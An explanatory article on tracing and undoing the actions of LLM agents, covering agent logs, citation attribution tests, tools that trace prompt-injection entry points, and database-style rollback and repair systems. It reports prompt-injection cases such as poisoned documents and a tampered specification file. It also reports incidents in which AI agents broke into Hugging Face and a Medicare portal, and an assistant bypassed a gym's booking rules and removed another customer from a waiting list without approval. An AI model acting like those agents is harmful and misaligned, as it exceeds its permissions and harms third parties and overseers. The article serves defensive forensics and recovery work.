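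OpenClaw saves whatever reasoning the model's provider returns. For leading models such as Claude and Gemini, this is a summary and an encrypted version that an investigator can't read. Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash informative, but they note that models often leave out the cues that shaped an answer.

#### Runtime logs

OpenClaw also writes runtime logs, which record when each tool call started and ended and can list the tools available to the model. If a call appears in the log but not in the session file, that suggests somebody edited the session file. OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours when it starts, so an investigator who restarts it could destroy evidence. Copying the disk first avoids this.

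#### The same request can leave different traces

OpenClaw behaved differently across runs even when Gruber and Hilgert held fixed everything they could control. When they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes added a line to a file of regular duties. An investigator who finds no scheduled task therefore can't conclude that nobody asked for a reminder. Settings files and folder layouts stayed the same between runs, so an investigator can infer more from their absence.

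The study covers one version of OpenClaw on one operating system. It excludes memory and network traffic, and it didn't test how long the files last in normal use. OpenClaw's code was also changing quickly, so the catalogue may need frequent updates.

### The earlier AutoGen study

Investigators had much less evidence to work with in an earlier study of AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building teams of agents that work by exchanging messages. In *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen*, Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues (2024) gave it three tasks on a Windows 10 virtual machine: count prime numbers with a C++ program, write a sales email for car insurance, and show C++ code that might crash. They then examined the disk, memory and network traffic. One aim was to find out whether an investigator could tell a person's prompts from an agent's.

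The disk and the network traffic clearly showed that someone had used AutoGen, but Walker and colleagues found little evidence for attribution outside the computer's memory, whose contents are normally lost when the machine is switched off. Gruber and Hilgert's later comparison helps explain why. AutoGen didn't keep its agents' conversations on disk, and the traffic to OpenAI was encrypted. If the stock agent had run on this version of AutoGen, an investigator could have shown that the company used the software, but probably not which agent wrote 40.

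The two studies differ partly because of their methods. Gruber and Hilgert point out that Walker and colleagues didn't include reasoning or structured records of actions among the types of evidence to look for. Even so, an operator's choice of agent framework determines what an investigator will find on the disk.

### Why a correct guess is not a finding

Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs and concluded that even a detailed log may not support what an investigator infers from it. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* with one type of evidence, the table that connects an agent's citations to actual records.

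The researchers used saved runs from a simulated bank in AgentDojo, a test environment for attacks on agents. They had asked each agent to list the inputs behind an action, using short labels such as `in-3`. They selected 64 cases, each with one action and one value, such as the account number for a transfer. Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then acted as investigators. Their tasks included identifying the earlier records that contained the value and deciding which of those the agent had cited.

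The answer to the second question is the set

J = H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B},

where H is the set of earlier records that contain the value, B is the set of labels the agent cited, and m is the table that gives the record for each label. In one case, an agent read a bill with an account number on it, sent money to that account and cited `in-3`. The bill was the only earlier record in the evidence with that number, so `in-3` probably meant the bill. But it could also have meant the customer's request, which Yun and colleagues had withheld. Only the table could settle the question.

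In 28 of the 64 cases, the citation question couldn't be answered without the table, so the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient. In the others, the agent had cited nothing, or no earlier record contained the value.

| Result in the 28 cases | Sonnet | Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Without the table: said the evidence was insufficient | 2 | 7 |
| Without the table: named a source anyway | 26 | 21 |
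| Of those, matched the full record | 22 | 12 |
| With the table: gave a correct, supported answer | 24 | 21 |

Sonnet went wrong by filling a gap in the evidence with a plausible guess. Its search of the log wasn't the problem, since it found every record that contained the value in all 64 cases.

A score based only on correct answers would credit Sonnet with 22 of its 26 guesses, but nobody with the same evidence could have told those 22 from the 4 wrong ones. A finding has to let somebody else check the link from the evidence to the conclusion, and here that link was missing. Asking a second model wouldn't necessarily help. In the cases without the table, the two models gave the same correct but unsupported answer 11 times, probably because the same guess seemed plausible to both.

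Suppose the purchasing agent in the stock dispute had read two records containing the number 40: the stock record and a supplier's price list with a minimum order of 40. The agent cites `in-2` as the basis for its order. An investigator who guesses that `in-2` is the stock record would trace the order to the stock agent. That guess may well be right, but a company shouldn't change an agent's permissions or refuse to pay a supplier because of a guess.

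Even with the table, Sonnet made unsupported claims in 4 of the 28 cases and Luna in 5. An ordinary program that matched text and looked up labels gave the justified answer in all 64 cases, with or without the table. Investigators should use such a program for these questions and keep language models for tasks that need interpretation.

The test used one simulated bank and 13 types of task, and each model answered each case once per condition. Yun and colleagues removed the table on purpose, so their results don't indicate how often real logs lack one.

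### Origin and the entry point of an attack

Some investigations need to connect the agent's log to the application's source code. Attacks on agents often deliver harmful content as ordinary data, such as a web page with hidden instructions or a false document in a knowledge base. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) presents Origin, a tool that finds the call in the code through which such content first entered.

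Their main example is GPT-Researcher, which writes reports based on web pages and the user's own documents. One report contained false information. The log listed the research plan, the web pages and the requests to the model, which was enough to rule out an invented answer or a manipulated page. That left a poisoned document as the cause, but the log didn't record which part of the code had loaded it. The code had 1,895 calls that could bring in outside data, and clues from the log only narrowed these to 1,518. Checking each by hand would have taken hours.

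Origin analyses the source code without running it and maps how data could pass from one variable to another. It then sorts the application's functions into a few regions, such as the one that assembles the model's prompt. Developers label the regions of a small share of the functions (2.4% to 8.9% in the tests), and Origin infers the rest. An investigator can then search for paths between regions, such as from stored knowledge to the prompt, and use a second query to find the exact call.

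Cai and colleagues tested Origin on eight attack incidents in five applications. It led to the correct call each time, with no other candidates, after two queries in five incidents and four in the other three. The first type of query reduced the number of variables to inspect by 64% to 94%. The smallest reduction, in GPT-Researcher, left 2,605 of 7,284 variables, so the second type of query was still needed. The team also gave three existing code-analysis tools the correct start and end points for each attack. Only one of the 24 attempts found anything on the correct path.

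Origin's sorting is less accurate than its final answers. Depending on the application, 70% to 88% of its assignments to regions were correct. These errors didn't hide the entry point in any of the eight test incidents, but that is too few to show how often they would.

One incident resembles the stock error. In MetaGPT, a team of agents that write software, an architect agent saves a specification to a file and an engineer agent later reads it. An attacker changed the file in between, and the engineer agent wrote code for the wrong task. Origin identified the call that read the file but not who had changed it, because it analyses code rather than the history of the data. To find the specific document in the GPT-Researcher case, the investigator would also need a log of the call's arguments. If nobody logged them, the developers at least learn where to add logging.

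Origin is limited to predefined workflows, in which the application's code determines the order of the steps. Cai and colleagues say that most existing agent applications work this way. In systems such as OpenClaw, however, the model chooses the next tool while the agent is running. The source code allows many sequences of tool calls and doesn't show which one the agent followed. Static analysis therefore usually can't determine which tool brought in the harmful data, and investigators have to depend on records of the run.

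### Three incidents from 2026

#### Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was developing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its side and counted 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The reconstructed timeline ran from 9 to 13 July. The company warned that such agents increase the amount of evidence defenders must interpret.

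According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's own report dated the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July, with earlier activity in May. The one-day difference could come from time zones or from a different choice of first action. Even a one-day difference could matter in a dispute over which of two events came first.

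The delay in identifying the operator was more serious. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data had been affected, and only afterwards learned that its own agents were responsible. People familiar with the investigation told iTnews that OpenAI hadn't noticed until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat (*Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*). OpenAI later published a detailed report, which suggests that it had many of the necessary records but hadn't examined them in time.

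#### The Medicare statistics portal

An OpenAI agent also reached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) sets out the dates, based on OpenAI's account, official statements and reports in the Guardian:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing older training and evaluation runs |
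| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email |
| 15 September | Services Australia notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI's review established that the agent got in by making the server run instructions sent through a public reporting page, without an account or password. OpenAI's email also named an affected page and a data file. The government later said that the agent had accessed public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

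The extent of the access took longer to establish. On 24 September, 98 days after the event, Hollingworth (2026) wrote in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may have been compromised. By 3 October, Bot Mutiny was reporting that the agent had reached four systems in total.

About eight weeks passed before OpenAI found the activity, and another four before it told Services Australia. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Better provenance records could have shortened the first delay, but only if someone had checked them. The second delay resulted from a decision about when to disclose. Meanwhile, Services Australia could have been losing its own logs of the access without knowing it needed them.

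#### The gym waiting list

In the third, much smaller incident, an AI assistant changed an Australian gym's booking system so it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. According to a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the user hadn't explicitly approved the removal and the agent couldn't reverse it.

In this case, the agent that acted was known, but it was harder to determine how far the user was responsible. Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting actions into four groups: those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent started itself, and those an investigator can't classify. The removal seems to fit the second group, since it served the user's goal by a method the user hadn't chosen. A session file with the exact request would help investigators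 decide, but they could still disagree about what the request implied.

### How long to keep records

An investigator can use a record only if it still exists when someone discovers the problem. OpenClaw keeps runtime logs for 24 hours and may delete an entry in its list of sub-agent runs 60 minutes after creating it. OpenAI took about two months to find the Medicare access, and a quarterly stock count could take three months to reveal the false stock figure of 40.

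The European Union's AI Act sets a longer minimum retention period for logs from high-risk AI systems. These systems must be able to log events automatically, and their providers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws require something different. Six months would have covered the delay in the Medicare case and the quarterly stock count.

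The duty covers only the Act's high-risk category, which includes certain uses in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. An agent that orders ordinary warehouse goods would probably fall outside it. The original start date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

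For most high-risk systems, the Act says what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation, but doesn't list the fields they must contain. A company could therefore keep its logs for six months and still lack the previous stock quantity, the prompt the purchasing agent received or the table that explains its citations. An operator that wants to investigate and repair agents' mistakes has to specify those fields itself and keep them for at least as long as its slowest routine check takes to reveal an error.

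## How agent workflows undo their own actions

Once the unwanted order has been traced to the stock agent, someone still has to reverse it. How much they can reverse depends on what kind of action each agent took.

### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes. A read-only action changes nothing outside the agent. A reversible action has an exact inverse, such as deleting a file the agent just created. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can lead to an acceptable state, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. An irreversible action has no compensation, or none at a reasonable price.

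| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stock agent changes 400 to 40 | Reversible | The company can write 400 back if it kept the old value |
| Employee changes Bay 2 to Bay 7 | Reversible | The company could write Bay 2 back, but the change was correct |
| Purchasing agent reads the record | Read-only | There is nothing to undo |
| Purchasing agent orders 360 units | Compensable | The supplier can cancel and refund $7,200 |
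| Supplier's agent accepts the order | Compensable | The same cancellation withdraws the acceptance |
| Supplier's agent books a carrier | Irreversible | The carrier keeps the $150 |
| Supplier's agent emails a confirmation | Compensable | A correction can follow, though Waghmare and Sufi would call the email irreversible |

The carrier booking is a borderline case. Like the ticket, it can be cancelled for a fee, but the fee is the whole price, so cancelling would save the driver a trip without recovering any money.

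An action's class depends on the tools available. If the supplier didn't accept cancellations, the same order would be irreversible. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better model or planner can't reduce the cost of undoing an action an agent has already taken. Developers can reduce it only by changing the tools or the workflow, for instance by adding a way to cancel or leaving irreversible steps until last.

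They also define a reversibility ratio for each task:

ρ = (number of read-only and reversible tools) / (number of all tools).

From this they conclude that a run of n actions will contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are difficult or impossible to undo. This is true only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. The purchasing agent has one tool for reading records and one for placing orders, so ρ = 1/2. If it reads 50 records and places one order, the formula predicts at least 25 such actions, but the run contains only one, the order.

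### Cutting back an agent's context

*Atomix* (2026) points out that cutting back an agent's context doesn't undo an email it sent or a booking it made. Doing so can also duplicate these actions, because the restored agent writes its next requests from scratch and an outside service may treat a slightly different request as a new one. *Always-On Agents* warns that recovery can therefore repeat a payment or reuse a permission that the agent has already used up.

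*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a prototype, ACRFence, that logs irreversible effects to prevent this. After a restore, it either replays the recorded effect, much as Fowler's gateway does, or treats the run as a separate fork. The method works only if someone has identified the effect as irreversible.

When a user changes an instruction during a run, the software also has to decide how far back to go. Zhai and colleagues cut the context just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction. In tests with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as restarting the task, which wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps. However, their procedure undoes everything after the cut, including actions that don't conflict. If the purchasing agent had ordered 50 products and only the third order was wrong, the procedure would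 cancel all 48 orders from the third onward.

### The saga pattern

Database researchers met a similar problem long before AI agents. A transaction is a group of database operations that takes effect completely or not at all. A transaction that runs for a long time holds on to database resources and delays shorter ones. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a task into a sequence of smaller transactions, with other users' work allowed in between. Each small transaction T has a compensating transaction C. If a four-step saga fails at its fourth step, the system runs:

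```
T1, T2, T3, (T4 fails), C3, C2, C1
```

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. *Automated Compensation*, a University of Washington lecture slide, adds that the system must have the inputs each compensation needs, for example by logging them, and must ensure that the compensation can still run. To cancel the stock order, the buyer needs the supplier's order number, and the supplier must still accept cancellations.

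The drawback of a saga is that others can see its unfinished work. If the stock agent's edit were one step of a saga, the purchasing agent could read the quantity as 40 and place its order before a later step failed. The compensation would restore the quantity to 400, but it wouldn't cancel the order.

### Cancelling the order

The supplier's handling of the order can serve as a saga with three steps.

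| Step | Compensation, last step first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Email the confirmation | Email a correction | Readers have already seen the first email |
| 2. Book the carrier for $150 | Cancel the booking | The truck doesn't come, but the carrier keeps $150 |
| 1. Accept the order for $7,200 | Cancel the order and refund the buyer | The buyer gets $7,200 back |

If the supplier made the buyer pay the carrier's fee, the refund would be $7,050. A warehouse worker who read the confirmation may also have cleared space for 360 units, and the correction won't undo that work.

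Undoing the steps in reverse order protects the supplier. If the supplier refunded the buyer first and then failed to cancel the carrier, the goods could ship without payment.

On the buyer's side, undoing the actions in strict reverse order could trigger a second purchase. The company would cancel the order first and correct the stock record last. In between, the record would show 40 with nothing on order, and the purchasing agent's rule would require it to order another 360 units. The company should therefore pause the purchasing agent or correct the quantity first. Reverse order suits the steps of a single workflow, but here the edit and the purchase belong to separate workflows.

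### Robust Agent Compensation

Few developers can write recovery code for every path an agent might take, because the model chooses the steps as it goes. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, present software that works from a log of what the agent actually did. It attaches to an existing agent framework and works as follows:

1. Before a tool runs, RAC logs the call as pending. Afterwards, it marks the call as completed and saves the result, or marks it as failed.
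2. If a failure looks temporary, RAC retries the call, with pauses between attempts.
3. If that doesn't work, a model looks for another tool that could do the same job.
4. If there is none, or it fails too, RAC uses the log to build a graph of the run's tool calls. It reverses the graph so that it undoes each step before any step it depended on.
5. For each call, RAC finds the compensating tool, fills in its inputs from the log and runs it.
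6. RAC adds a summary of the failure and the compensations to the agent's context, and the agent decides what to do next.

The graph has little effect so far because RAC undoes every call in the run in reverse log order. If one of the purchasing agent's 50 orders failed permanently, RAC would cancel all the others from that run.

RAC can learn which tool undoes which in three ways. A developer can list the pairs in the agent's settings, or the tool's author can add a line to its MCP description:

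```
"name": "place_order",
"annotations": { "x-compensation-tool": "cancel_order" }
```

If neither has done so, a model guesses. If nobody has specified the inputs, a model also has to match them, for instance by finding the order number in the supplier's reply.

#### When compensation goes wrong

If a compensation fails, RAC's published procedure stops, logs the error and reports it to the user. Any earlier steps it hasn't reached stay in place, so a person has to finish the rollback.

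If RAC finds no compensating tool, it treats the original tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error instead would disrupt harmless actions, such as printing, that have no inverse. But if the model overlooked `cancel_order`, RAC would leave a $7,200 order in place and still report a complete rollback. The researchers leave alternatives, such as letting the user decide, for future work.

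Retries can also repeat an action that succeeded but whose confirmation was lost. *UndoBench* (2026), an agent recovery benchmark with 36 workflows and 36 faults, gives the example of a payment. RAC could make the payment twice unless the payment service supported idempotency keys.

RAC also wouldn't react to the stock error by itself, because it starts when a tool call fails or a developer's check reports a problem. In the stock example, every call succeeded. Once a person found the mistake, RAC's log could supply the order number for the cancellation.

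### SagaLLM and STRATUS

*SagaLLM* (2025) also pairs each operation with a compensating one, but relies more on the model. According to Perera and colleagues, the model first writes a plan for the whole task, which a person approves. The model then turns the plan into a program that includes a compensation for each step. If a step fails, the program runs the compensations in reverse order. A separate agent checks the results and can trigger a new plan.

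Planning ahead lets a person notice that an action has no compensating step before the agent orders anything. But SagaLLM relies on a model to write the program, choose the compensating tools and find their inputs, and a mistake in any of these could prevent an action from being undone.

STRATUS is a team of agents that repairs failures in cloud systems. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes how STRATUS divides repairs into bounded transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. An undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken. STRATUS keeps or reverses each transaction based on a measure of the problem's severity, so it can withdraw a repair that makes an outage worse.

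This design works when software can measure damage soon after an action. It would miss the stock agent's edit, because a quantity of 40 causes no outage and looks like ordinary data.

### How RAC and SagaLLM performed

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM, a plain agent, and the same agent with instructions on how to recover. All used Gemini 2.5 Flash and simulated tools, with three runs per task. SagaLLM's published code failed to run properly and its authors didn't reply, so Perera's team repaired it. The SagaLLM results are therefore for a modified version.

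On customer-service tasks, RAC succeeded in 97% of airline cases, 100% of retail cases and 99% of telecom cases. SagaLLM succeeded in 97%, 98% and 100%, and the plain agent in 82%, 90% and 45%. Handing the customer to a person counts as a success here if the agent leaves no side effects. In the telecom cases, RAC fully completed 99% of tasks, while SagaLLM fully completed only 2%.

On five planning tasks whose instructions named the possible failures, the plain agent succeeded every time, so RAC could not improve the success rate. RAC took 14 to 32 seconds per task, while SagaLLM took 106 to 646. RAC's result on one of these tasks is unclear because one table in the paper lists three successes in three runs and another lists one success.

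The most useful test used three new tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention.

| Task | Plain agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine fails temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| A machine fails permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

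SagaLLM sometimes got stuck replanning. In an extra run, with no limits, of the permanent-failure task, it replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens and performed about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it stopped. With real tools, many of those compensations could have been cancellation requests to other companies.

The flight task is the closest to a real saga, because the agent has to cancel two bookings that succeeded. RAC used about twice as many tokens as SagaLLM on this task, so the paper's claim that RAC is 1.5 to 8 times more efficient on complex problems doesn't hold here. With GPT-5.4, a more capable model, every system failed the task in all three runs. Perera and colleagues suspect hallucinations. RAC relied on the model to identify the compensating tools, and the paper gives no flight results with tools and their compensating tools paired by hand, so it is unclear whether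 a developer could have fixed the problem by listing `cancel_flight` in the settings.

### Checks before an action

Software can also work out how to undo an action before allowing it. POLAR uses the current state of the data and a hand-written description of each tool to search for a sequence of steps that would reverse the proposed call, and it scores each step.

| How the step can be undone | Score |
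|---|---|
| By an exact inverse | w |
| By an inverse that works only under some condition | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| By compensation, with some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| Not at all, because it uses something up | 0 |
| Not at all, because it has an outside side effect | 0 |

Here w is the confidence of the person who wrote the description, from just above 0 to 1. The loss is that person's estimate of what compensation can't recover. A sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps, and POLAR rejects the call if that score is below 0.80.

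Suppose the company gave `cancel_order` a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1. The order would score 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and POLAR would allow it. It would also allow the stock agent's edit, which has an exact inverse. Both actions contributed to the loss, but POLAR checks whether a company can undo an action, not whether the action is right.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. It improved the average score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on airline tasks, while GPT-OSS-120B lost 0.24 on retail tasks. In the retail tests, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they have outside effects, although customers can have good reasons for requesting them.

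The airline gains may have little to do with finding recovery paths. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues kept only the rule for exact inverses. No airline tool had an exact inverse, so this version refused nearly every change, yet it gained 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The scores measured completed tasks, not prevented harm, and POLAR never ran its recovery sequences to see if they worked.

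TaskVM leaves more of the decision to the user. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a system for agents that operate applications through the screen. The user enters the values they want and marks facts that must not change. To repair the stock record, an employee would enter a quantity of 400 and mark the location, Bay 7, as a fact to keep. A separate model then checks the screen to confirm both.

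TaskVM labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows the user which steps it can restore and marks those it can't compensate automatically. For the stock error, such a preview could list the quantity as restorable, the order as cancellable and the $150 as lost.

TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 automated tests, while an agent working directly on the screen did so in 18. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long. It restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that required it. In a study with 37 people, participants felt more able to recover from mistakes with TaskVM than with a chat interface, and trusted it more, even though both showed the same outcomes. That trust could be misplaced if restoration fails in a third of cases, as it did in the trials.

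### How many systems offer rollback

*Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on agents with persistent state and found that 27, or about 6%, offered any form of rollback. The share was zero before 2025 and 9.5% in 2026. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after data was corrupted, or what resources it required.

That count combines the survey's three kinds of rollback (of stored facts, workflows and outside effects), so an agent that could only restore its own notes would count the same as one that could cancel the $7,200 order. Most of the 27 may therefore be of little use in the stock example.

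The exact number is also uncertain. When a second person coded part of the collection, the two coders agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them had marked as offering rollback. The 435 works also include benchmarks, surveys and older theory, so the share among working systems is probably higher than 6%.

Newer tools have the same weakness, because they can undo effects outside the operator's own systems only as far as the outside provider allows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists several of these tools, including Planarian, which saves local state and records compensating actions for remote changes.

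### When agents' work overlaps

Undoing one agent's action can damage another agent's valid work. Suppose the $7,200 order had qualified the company for a bulk discount, and a second agent had then ordered packaging at the lower price. Cancelling the first order could remove that discount and make the packaging more expensive.

Two valid changes can also conflict. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) describes one agent that deletes a definition from a program because nothing refers to it, while another agent sees the definition and adds a reference to it. Undoing either change would repair the program but discard that agent's work. The paper suggests that agents could instead revise their changes until the result meets the application's rules, for example by pointing the new reference to a different definition.

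Databases often prevent conflicts with locks, which make other operations wait. Locks are awkward for agents because an agent may plan for a long time between reading a value and acting on it. *Atomix* notes that locking each tool call leaves that gap unprotected, while locking the whole workflow holds up unrelated work.

*CoAgent* (2026) recommends a stricter goal called serialisability, which requires agents working at the same time to produce a result they could also have produced by working one after another. But the agents in the stock example already met this standard. The stock agent finished its edit before the purchasing agent read the record, so controlling the timing wouldn't have stopped the purchase order.

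### Staging and branches

Delaying an action can avoid the need to undo it. Atomix groups an agent's actions into a transaction and holds back irreversible ones until earlier conflicting work has finished. If the transaction fails, Atomix drops the actions it is still holding and compensates the others where it can. Atomix wouldn't have caught the stock error, because the stock agent had already finished. A delay helps only if a person or program checks the data before the delay ends.

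A branch is a separate copy of the data in which an agent can work without affecting others. If the stock agent had made its edit in a branch, a reviewer could have noticed the 90% drop and deleted the branch. The purchasing agent would never have read the 40, so nothing would have needed compensating.

Merging can still cause errors when several agents work on separate branches. CoAgent gives the example of an agent that reads which version of a service is running and sets up a test copy of that version. If another agent upgrades the service at the same time, the two branches change different items and can merge without a conflict, but the test copy is out of date.

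The supplier's database and the carrier's schedule are outside the company's branches. The company could keep the order as a draft until somebody had checked the shelf in Bay 7, but if 360 units really were missing, the check would delay a delivery the company needed.

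## How one agent's effects are removed while other work is kept

A branch or a draft order helps only if the company set it up before the error. Once the stock agent's edit is in the live record, other changes follow it. Restoring a backup would fix the count but lose the record of the move to Bay 7, so the next worker sent to fetch the goods would go to Bay 2 and find it empty.

The longer an error goes unnoticed, the more work is lost by restoring a backup from before it. *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* (Kim, 2014) gives the example of kernel.org, which distributes Linux. In 2011, its administrators discovered a break-in 17 days after it happened. They took the site offline for over a month, reinstalled the suspect servers and restored the last backup from before the attack, losing all data added since then.

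### The repair algorithm

Selective repair also uses saved versions, but it restores only what the bad action affected and then reconstructs the later work. It takes four steps:

1. Find the bad action and replace it in the recorded history with one that does nothing.
2. Roll back whatever that action changed to a version from before the change.
3. Go through the later actions in their original order. Re-execute each one that wrote to something now rolled back, or whose inputs are no longer the same.
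4. If a re-executed action gives a new result, treat everything that depends on the result in the same way. If the result is the same, leave the later work alone.

The repair ends when no remaining action has a changed input. In the stock example, suppose a delivery planner had also read the record to find where the goods were.

| Later action | Effect of the repair on its input | What the software does |
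|---|---|---|
| Employee enters Bay 7 | None | Keeps the new location, or writes it again if the whole record was rolled back |
| Purchasing agent reads the quantity | 40 becomes 400 | Re-executes the agent, which places no order |
| Delivery planner reads the location | None, still Bay 7 | Keeps the original delivery plan |

The record ends up as 400 units in Bay 7. Given that record, the order shouldn't have been placed, so the repair has to continue at the supplier.

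### From an email server to a whole computer

Brown and Patterson's undoable email store (2003), an early system of this kind, recorded each operation on an email server as a "verb", such as a command to deliver a message. After an operator's mistake, the software rolled the server back, the operator corrected the mistake, and the software replayed the verbs. Chandra (2013), in *Automated Intrusion Recovery for Web Applications*, points out that the system replayed every later operation, including those the mistake hadn't affected. The system also couldn't repair changes made outside the verbs, for example by an intruder who had guessed the administrator's password.

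Retro, which Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010) presented in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, extended repair to a whole Linux computer. It records an action history graph of data objects, such as files, and actor objects, such as running programs. The graph links each action to the objects it read and wrote. It also contains saved versions of the objects and enough detail to run each action again, which a graph used only for tracing would lack.

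Kim illustrates Retro's repair process with an example in which an intruder, Eve, adds an account for herself to a computer's password file. An administrator then adds an account for Alice to the same file, and Alice logs in. Retro rolls the file back to before Eve's change and re-executes the command that added Alice. Alice's login also read the file, so a simple dependency search would mark her whole session as affected. Retro instead re-executes only the small function that looked up her entry. If the function returns the same entry as before, Retro leaves her session as it was.

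These comparisons prevented a lot of unnecessary work. In a test based on Eve's attack, Retro repaired 58 processes with them and 513 without. In another test, where an attacker had changed the administrator's password, it repaired 1 process with them and 430 without. The comparisons didn't help when an attacker had replaced the program that handles logins. Every later login depended on that program, so Retro had to repair 530 processes either way. An error in instructions that all of a company's agents read would probably spread just as widely.

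Retro fully repaired the damage from all ten attacks in its tests. Kim writes in the summary that six needed no input from a person, but the detailed results list only five. In the others, someone had to either confirm that a login belonged to the attacker or could be ignored, or redo some work by hand. For instance, after replacing the false login program, Retro couldn't rerun what had happened on the users' own computers, so it prompted the administrator to repeat each remote session.

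Kim and colleagues report that recording with Retro increased running time by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day. The lower figures come from a website for submitting conference papers, and the highest slowdown comes from a web server sending small files at full speed. A second processor core reduced the slowdown to 18–33% for the two most demanding workloads and almost to zero for the conference site. A company that kept logs for the three months between stock counts would need about 360 GB of storage at the lowest rate and 13.5 TB at the highest.

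Retro assumes that its log is complete and that nobody has compromised the kernel. The kernel recorders lost many events in later benchmarks, so the first assumption is hard to meet.

#### Warp and changes made through a form

Warp, a 2011 successor to Retro, repairs web applications. It keeps past versions of database rows and records what users do in their browsers.

The browser recording matters because many web forms save every field at once. Suppose the employee opened the stock record in a form, changed Bay 2 to Bay 7 and clicked "Save", which sent the new location and the false quantity of 40 together. If the repair software resent that request, it would put the error back. Warp instead opens a repaired version of the page, which would now show 400, and repeats only what the user typed. If the typing no longer makes sense on the repaired page, Warp reports a conflict for a person to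 resolve.

Warp also lets an administrator start a repair with a software patch. It applies the patch retroactively, re-executes the requests that may have used the faulty code, and keeps the corrected results. A similar approach for agents might apply a new rule, such as refusing any 90% drop in stock without a physical count, to all edits from the past month.

### Aire and repair between organisations

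Retro and Warp can't change another company's records. *Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) addresses this with Aire, a system in which each service repairs its own data and then notifies other services which past messages were wrong. No service has to reveal its internal data or accept instructions from a central coordinator.

#### Four repair messages

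During normal operation, Aire gives every request and response an identifier, which both sides store. A later repair message uses the identifier to refer to the original request or response.

| Message | Meaning | In the stock example |
|---|---|---|
| `delete` | Treat a past request as if nobody had sent it | The buyer withdraws the order for 360 units |
| `replace` | Substitute a corrected request | If 10 units really were missing, the buyer changes 360 to 10 |
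| `create` | Run a new request at a point in the past | The buyer adds an order that it should have placed last week |
| `replace_response` | Correct an earlier answer | The supplier withdraws its confirmation |

If the supplier accepted the `delete` message, its copy of Aire would roll back the order and re-execute whatever had depended on it. Without an order, the supplier would have no reason to book a carrier, so it would send the carrier a `delete` message too.

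The `create` message must specify when the new request should run, but two companies' clocks may disagree. The sender therefore names two earlier requests between the same two services and asks the supplier to run the new one between them. This can't establish the new request's order relative to messages the supplier exchanged with anyone else.

#### Services that are offline

In Aire, each service repairs its own data immediately and queues messages for services that are unavailable. If several messages concern the same request, Aire sends only the latest. If Aire waited for every service to be available, an attacker could block the whole recovery by involving a server that never answered.

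If a re-executed action needs an answer from a service that is offline, Aire temporarily gives the action a "timeout" response, which web software already has to handle, and continues. When the real answer arrives, Aire repairs the affected work again. If Aire can't deliver a message at all, it notifies the administrator, who can contact the other company.

#### Permission to request a repair

Aire lets each service decide which repair messages to accept, because an intruder could otherwise use them to attack the service by rewriting its history. The service's rule can use a read-only view of the database as it was when the original request arrived.

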